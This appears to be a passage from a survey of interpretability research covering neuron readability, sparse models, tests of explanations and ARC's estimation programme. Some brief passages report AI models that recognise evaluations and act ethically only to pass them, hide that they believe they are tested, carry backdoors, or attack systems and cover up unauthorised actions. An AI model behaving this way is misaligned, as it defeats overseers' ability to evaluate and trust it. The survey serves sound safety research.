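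A sparsity penalty can also distort the recovered circuit. Suppose a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A cross-layer transcoder's Dallas feature can write to every later layer, so it can supply the Texas feature's contribution itself. The Texas feature can then stay inactive, which lowers the penalty without changing the output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose circuit was known. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favored this. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models.

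In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, this bias would tend to hide the Texas step, so it can't explain why the step appeared. But it could have created or exaggerated the direct link from Dallas to Austin, and swapping Texas for California didn't test that link.

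## Whether individual neurons can be read

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they think most neurons mix too many features to be studied directly. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, disputed this in an essay presented as a working hypothesis. If neurons are readable, researchers can study a network without the errors and biases that come from training a second model.

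As recently as 2023, there seemed to be strong evidence that most individual neurons could not be read. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

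### What a neuron reads and writes

The neurons in many current language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each one calculates two sums from the residual stream x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The first sum, g·x, acts as a gate. SiLU is similar to ReLU but smooth. Its output is close to zero when g·x is very negative and close to g·x when g·x is large and positive. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector.

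If the gate is 4 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the other sum is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron adds a vector pointing in the opposite direction to w. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately, because different contexts can produce them. They can describe a neuron by the text that activates it or by what it adds to the residual stream.

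### The case against superposition

The neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The best-known example of superposition came from the same network. In 2019 Chris Olah and Cammarata found a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons in a form that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now thinks researchers misinterpreted these examples. No later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

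The essay's alternative is that neurons learn during training to detect new things related to what they already detect, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

Under superposition, a network can represent almost any features in the same neuron if they rarely occur together, so knowing which features share a neuron tells us little. If a neuron's new features instead develop from ones it already represents, the features that share it should be related, and we should be able to see how in earlier checkpoints.

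Cammarata tested the idea by retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. The new version had the same size and training data, but it included later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. In its last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron, the smallest versions should have done so the most.

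*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It found that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Both findings could be right, since Cammarata attributes much of the difficulty of reading neurons to old architectures.

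From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes. One tool wrongly gave this neuron unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata gives an overall figure mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and describes it as a rough indication. People can also easily find a connection between two things after seeing them together, so the estimate needs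 a test in which the judges don't know which combinations are real.

### Mixed neurons and superposition are different things

A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition, when the network has no more features than neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read each feature without interference. If both features are active with strength 1, the activations are (1.4, 0.2), and their inner product with each direction is 1.

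*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, concludes that mixed neurons are weak evidence for any particular explanation. They also appear in models with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The success of sparse autoencoders does not help identify the cause either, because they can recover interpretable features even without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. According to Africa's (2026) summary of Cammarata's essay, in *David Africa's Shortform*, the autoencoders Cammarata examined mostly found copies of existing neurons.

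By the same reasoning, readable neurons would not show that superposition is absent from the residual stream. Linsefors gives several reasons why a model close to its full capacity would use superposition there but not in its MLP neurons. One is noise. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, two random directions overlap by about 0.01, so 100 active features would disturb the reading of another feature by about 0.1. If every layer worked this way, the errors would pass from each layer to the next, and Linsefors thinks correcting them would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. The need for compression is also much greater in the residual stream, which all the layers share. Finally, the decomposition of a small language model described in the last section yielded fewer active MLP subcomponents than the model has neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons should have required more subcomponents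 than neurons.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give the best experimental evidence on the other side in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on their output for any token. Most of the neurons were easy to describe. They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture.

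This shows that compression can produce superposition. But the dense layer had to reproduce the work of thousands of specialised neurons, while Cammarata's smaller networks could learn broader concepts from the start.

Another of their results is evidence that a shortage of neurons is not the main cause of tangling. They asked a language model to describe neurons and then use each description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from text that did not.

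| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Giving the dense model eight times as many neurons made it only slightly more readable, and the difference is within the margin of error. Limiting how many neurons could be active at once had a much larger effect.

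### Keeping only the strongest activations

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many blocks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token.

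For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The team first tested how many activations matter by keeping the 320 strongest and setting the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Late in training, even small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss would undo the gains from at least the last 18 per cent of pre-training compute. The figure would be different for a larger model, but the weak activations clearly contribute to performance.

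Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

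- A judge model with only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- The judge also predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Where activations were high, putting these predictions in place of the real values undid 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

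The comparison with random text is the easiest of these tests to pass. A description as vague as "American places" might pick out passages about Colorado. Predicting activations token by token is harder, and so is writing text that sets a new activation record, because both require the description to capture what activates the neuron.

The 95 per cent is far above the 60.5 per cent for dense neurons in Korznikov and colleagues' small model. Part of the gap may come from differences between the networks, but the tests also differed. Korznikov and colleagues used a single pass by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, while Goodfire used agents that could run experiments. Better tools could therefore account for some of the change since 2023.

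### Judging neurons by their output

Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but their answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

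In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

However, a fixed vector may not always have the same meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. These experiments show that a vector's effect on later layers can vary greatly with its size and with what else is present, so a label such as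 "adds John" may hold only for activations of the size that the researcher examined. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments don't show that a model's own neurons behave this way.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) put neurons to practical use. They selected neurons by what activates each one and what it writes, with no further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained steering vectors.

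Neurons are especially convenient for studying fine-tuning because a fine-tuned model starts with the same neurons as its base model, so researchers can compare the two neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger), models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training, which fits the earlier evidence that training on bad advice strengthens existing personas in GPT-4o.

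The study also examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary test would not reveal the difference, because the model answers wrongly in either case.

### More models and stranger text

Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent.

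In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
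| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The same analysis qualifies Goodfire's result in two ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If we count its neurons, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

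The router can also make neurons seem more selective than they are. If it sends one expert mostly place names, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in place names. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

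These measurements show that the amount to read grows quickly with the size of the model. They don't show whether a person can understand a given neuron, so they don't contradict Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, and each one could still have a clear description.

Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), questions the choice of text. It notes that people want explanations mainly to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A good test is whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post suggests testing explanations on nonsense text, strange tokens known to confuse models, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

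The criticism is fair, because a description of a neuron based on ordinary text could be accurate on such text and still fail on unusual sentences, as many of the BERT copies did.

### Training networks to be readable

Developers can train networks to be easier to read. The changes to InceptionV1 had this effect, although their designers only wanted to help deep layers learn better. Deliberate attempts have mostly tried to reduce how much of a network is active at once.

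In 2022, Anthropic made an early attempt to make neurons easier to read by changing the nonlinear function so that they would be less active on average. Korznikov and colleagues note, as Anthropic also recognised, that lower activity can mask a neuron's extra roles without removing them. Their own model sets a hard limit of eight active neurons per layer. They traced how it completes a story in which Jack is hungry and goes looking for something to eat. Eleven neurons were enough to give "eat" 95 per cent of its original probability. These included neurons for individual words, one for hunger and several that favour verbs. Switching off all eleven still left "eat" with 20 per cent of its original probability, so other parts of the model also contribute to the prediction.

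They also used 35 models of different widths to estimate how much the limit raises the loss. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3 per cent, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets this. The increase is modest, but all 35 models are small and trained on simple stories.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and, after every AdamW update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

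The team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, holding every other part of the network at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pre-training loss. Switching off a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer has one neuron that is positive for both kinds of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the mark the model writes. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the network in total, so someone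 could plausibly find the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and understanding it allowed the team to predict a mistake. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The team therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability, which were not designed to be readable, made the same mistake.

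*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than neurons. It finds that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

Setting weights to zero reduces capability much more than limiting activations does. With the total number of weights fixed, more zeros make a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models do better at both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

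They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models to exchange activations at every layer through small translating networks, called bridges, so that either model could take over from the other partway through a calculation. If this works, changing a readable part of the sparse model should have a matching effect in the dense one. The results are preliminary.

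### From neurons to whole behaviours

Ordinary neurons may already be good enough to explain a single narrow behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly with everything else held at its average. Sparse autoencoders required about as many features. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured an MLP layer's output, after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

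The team also found neurons, in the same family of models, that link a city to its state before the model names the state's capital. This matches the example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the team didn't need a transcoder to find these neurons.

The verb circuit needs only 200 neurons, compared with 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model, mostly because it has to preserve only the model's preference between two forms of a verb in sentences built from a template. The Gemma test has to preserve predictions about any next word in general text. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 100-token reply involves nearly 29 million activations, so even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone would still have to work out which ones mattered and how they combined.

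MLP neurons are also only part of a transformer, because attention heads move information between tokens. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, forecasts in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Thinking in Silico* that MLP layers will be fairly tractable but that the residual stream and attention will each need other tools. The connections between neurons are also a difficulty. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that even perfectly readable features would probably have interference weights, because they communicate through the narrow residual stream. The same should be true of neurons.

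Neurons have one practical advantage over learned features for studying why training produced a behaviour. They exist at every checkpoint, so a researcher can follow one through training without fitting a new dictionary each time. This is how Cammarata watched a neuron for "iy" develop into one for "do it yourself". But a neuron's history doesn't show what caused it to change. If OpenAI had found a readable goblin neuron in ChatGPT, its staff could have watched it grow stronger from one model to the next, but they would still have needed the records of the Nerdy reward to find out why.

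## How explanations are tested

A plausible explanation of a network can still be wrong. The weakest evidence for an explanation is that it fits outputs the researcher has already seen. The evidence is stronger if the explanation also predicts outputs on new inputs, and stronger still if it predicts the effect of changing a part of the network it describes. The most demanding test is to predict how further training will change the network.

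### One explanation, four tests

Suppose a small spam filter looks for only two words. The input p is 1 if an email contains "prize" and 0 if not, and q does the same for "lottery". The filter has three neurons:

A = p, B = q, C = p + q

output = 0.2A + 0.2B + 1.5C − 1

A positive output means spam. A researcher who has overlooked C proposes that A detects "prize", B detects "lottery", and either one is enough for the filter to classify an email as spam. None of the emails seen so far contained both words.

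| Test | What the explanation predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with past emails | Spam if either word appears | Correct every time |
| Try a new email with both words | Spam | Spam (output 2.4) |
| Switch off A | "Prize" emails count as ordinary | Still spam (output 0.5) |
| Train on "prize" emails labelled ordinary | "Lottery" emails still count as spam | They become ordinary (output −0.15) |

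The explanation gives the right answer for every possible email, so testing it on more emails would never expose the mistake. It also correctly describes what A and B detect. But the output depends mostly on C, and switching C off lowers it from 0.7 to −0.8 for a "prize" email.

For the last test, the developer fine-tunes only the three output weights, using squared loss and a target of −1 for ordinary mail. A "prize" email activates A and C equally, so both their weights fall by 0.85. C also responds to "lottery", so the filter starts letting lottery spam through as well, though no training example mentioned lotteries. A developer who believed the explanation would not have predicted this.

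Some explanations described earlier have passed the harder tests. Removing the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified ruined the model's performance on modular addition, and Wang and Murfet's measurements predicted which extra strings would make a transformer count brackets. But predicting the result of further training also requires knowledge of the optimiser and the new data, so a prediction may be wrong even if the account of the mechanism is right. Someone can also predict the result correctly without knowing the mechanism, for example from how similar models responded to the same training.

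Any of these tests is more convincing if the researcher predicts the result before running it. Nguyen observes that such predictions are unusual in deep learning, where most successes come from exploratory experiments. Nguyen also distinguishes between getting similar numbers when an experiment is repeated and reaching the same conclusion when the set-up is changed. An explanation needs both, and the second is harder to achieve.

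### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 will look meaningful.

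*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many standard methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible explanations even when the network has random weights, and so has no learned mechanism to find.

| Method | What it produces | Result with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | A picture of which parts of an input matter | The maps can still look plausible |
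| Probes | A classifier that reads a property from activations | Accuracy can be surprisingly high |
| Sparse autoencoders | A dictionary of features | Some features seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | A set of parts that reproduces a behaviour | Small networks yield many incompatible explanations |
| Causal abstraction | A match between a network's parts and the steps of an algorithm | A proof shows that existing methods can find such matches |

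The obvious remedy is to run the same method on random networks and see whether the trained one does better. If k out of N random networks score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to bring this minimum below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of the model, although those on later layers came closer. Random layers scramble the words of a review without destroying all the information in them, so a probe can learn from labelled examples which scrambled patterns indicate a positive review.

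In a second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment used the 160-million-parameter Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network, so the model had learned some geography beyond what its embeddings contained. Comparing the results only with guessing would have made all the geographic information seem to come from the layers.

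A trained layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe's score is not evidence that the layer's training put it there. Answering other questions requires different controls, such as resetting a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a half-trained checkpoint. Several of these take very little compute because they don't require retraining the model.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

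*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate made from limited data, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

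where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a probe, the questions are about labelled examples, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and D counts wrong labels. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and D might be the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Researchers would report the remaining error, how much the result varies with the seed and the data, and how it compares with random controls. The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements because the purpose of that work is to generate hypotheses.

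The proposal requires researchers to make their choice of questions public, but it doesn't prevent them from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. Someone could also object that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper replies that the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, were statistical and that researchers introduced them one at a time. That is a fair reply for probes, but circuits have a further problem that neither more data nor a margin of error can solve.

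### Two circuits for the same behaviour

An explanation is identifiable if no other allowed explanation fits equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small network where identifiability fails. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so the output always equals X.

Researchers often test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the network still gives the right output. Suppose a network has two interchangeable parts, A and B, and either one alone gives the right output for both of the network's inputs. The explanations "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" then both pass with no errors, as does the circuit containing both parts. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. No general preference for simple explanations can break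 this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Switching off one part of a model at a time can make important parts look irrelevant. If parts A and B can each produce the same output, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. In language models, removing an important part sometimes has little effect because other parts compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect.

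A better experiment sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that includes only A, so only the circuit with both remains. The experiment gives a part the value it would have on a different input, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

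This ambiguity has practical consequences, unlike the order in which a network's neurons are numbered. If a developer deleted A to remove the behaviour, the behaviour would remain.

In this example we know which experiment separates the explanations, but in a large network a backup part may work only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance where to look. An algorithm can also pass a value-swapping test even though the network does not use it, if researchers allow a flexible enough match between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible circuits that reproduced the behaviour, even when researchers kept only the smallest ones. In such cases, researchers should report a list of the circuits that fit.

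### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps anyone do something. By this standard, researchers at Google DeepMind were disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 working on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they say they measured progress badly. They had tracked how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what an autoencoder with that error would be useful for.

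The team learned more from practical tasks, where the results were mostly poor. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but the classifier mostly did not. Autoencoders were also disappointing for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team still finds them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

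The team has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers choose a safety problem and then a proxy task, which is a measurable task where success would convince them they had made progress on the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

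*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model at first showed no misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda stresses that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

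DeepMind's researchers made the change because near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to them, while very incomplete understanding has already proved useful. They also found it easy to fool themselves without a task that could prove them wrong. They do not say that ambitious work should stop, and they accept that it might succeed with more time. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to the introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin.

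The team's results are good evidence against autoencoders on the tasks it tried, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of explanation. Tests on practical tasks also still need controls, because a score without a random baseline or a margin of error can mislead.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that practical scores will crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model take more resources to run, yet they have to beat methods that don't, so research survives by scoring well rather than by explaining the most. One commenter on DeepMind's post objected more broadly that nobody can predict the use of an important discovery before making it, so Newton and Darwin could hardly have chosen their research by its expected use. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

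### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on features and attribution graphs, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim was once to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components, but that over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

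Reading what a model writes may no longer be enough to explain its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of incidents to investigate is also growing. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision.

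*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool in which one copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

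Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, so a description could contain an invented detail and still score well. The descriptions also don't identify which part of the activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents did better with the tool than without it. This is good evidence that the descriptions help investigators find leads to test.

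### Why some researchers still want complete explanations

A partial explanation may leave out the part that matters. If an auditor understands 95 per cent of what a model does on ordinary prompts, the remaining 5 per cent could include the behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. Monitoring has a similar gap, because a monitor can detect only the kinds of thought it was built to recognise.

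Complete explanations may also be closer than they seemed a few years ago. If most neurons are readable, as Cammarata argues, AI agents could run far more experiments on them than people could. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that success is near, because readable neurons would be only a first step.

A third view is that an explanation can be complete even if no one can read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches AI safety theory, is trying to build such explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet that directly addresses the central difficulties of alignment.

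### Competing with random sampling

You can estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. With N runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that a good explanation should let a computer estimate the average at least as accurately in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure.

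For example, suppose the weighted sum of a ReLU neuron's inputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives an average activation of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron. Averaging 100 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.06, and reducing that error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 runs.

An explanation's advantage over sampling alone is greatest for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about three million samples in all, whereas observing the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸.

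ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, roughly, every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description, that a general algorithm can use to match sampling at every level of accuracy. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term ARC admits it cannot yet define formally. For example, if the algorithm runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it may not infer that the other inputs also give 1 unless the network's structure provides a reason.

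As stated, the principle could be satisfied by an explanation that simply contains the average. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, the context, and requires accurate averages for randomly chosen contexts. There are too many contexts for a short explanation to list the average for each.

ARC asks only that reasoning match sampling, because some networks have little structure to use. For example, if the average depends on 1,024 effectively random results and there is time to check 512, reasoning does only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks, which have more structure.

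According to a second version of the principle, an algorithm can build up the explanation during training, as the weights change, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the total computation. It would also connect the question of how a model works with the question of how it developed, since the explanation would come from a record of the model's development.

This standard is stricter than asking an explanation to predict new outputs, because it also limits the time allowed. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes it as a welcome, clear goal for a field whose goals have often been vague. But a person might learn nothing from an explanation that met the standard. ARC expects explanations to be written in a formal language, as large as the network, and possibly as incomprehensible.

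### ARC's results so far

ARC's main result is for networks with random weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that never runs the network on an input. Instead, it uses the distribution of the inputs to estimate the means, variances and correlations of the activations, layer by layer. It also tracks some of the ways the activations depart from a bell curve.

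ARC proved that, for networks with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling as n grows. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computation. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They could also sometimes estimate, to within 30 per cent, the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computation. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code, and they work less well on deeper networks.

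ARC hopes eventually to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from its weights and then train the model to reduce that probability, without having to see a failure. As a first demonstration, the team trained a small network to imitate another by gradient descent on an estimated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

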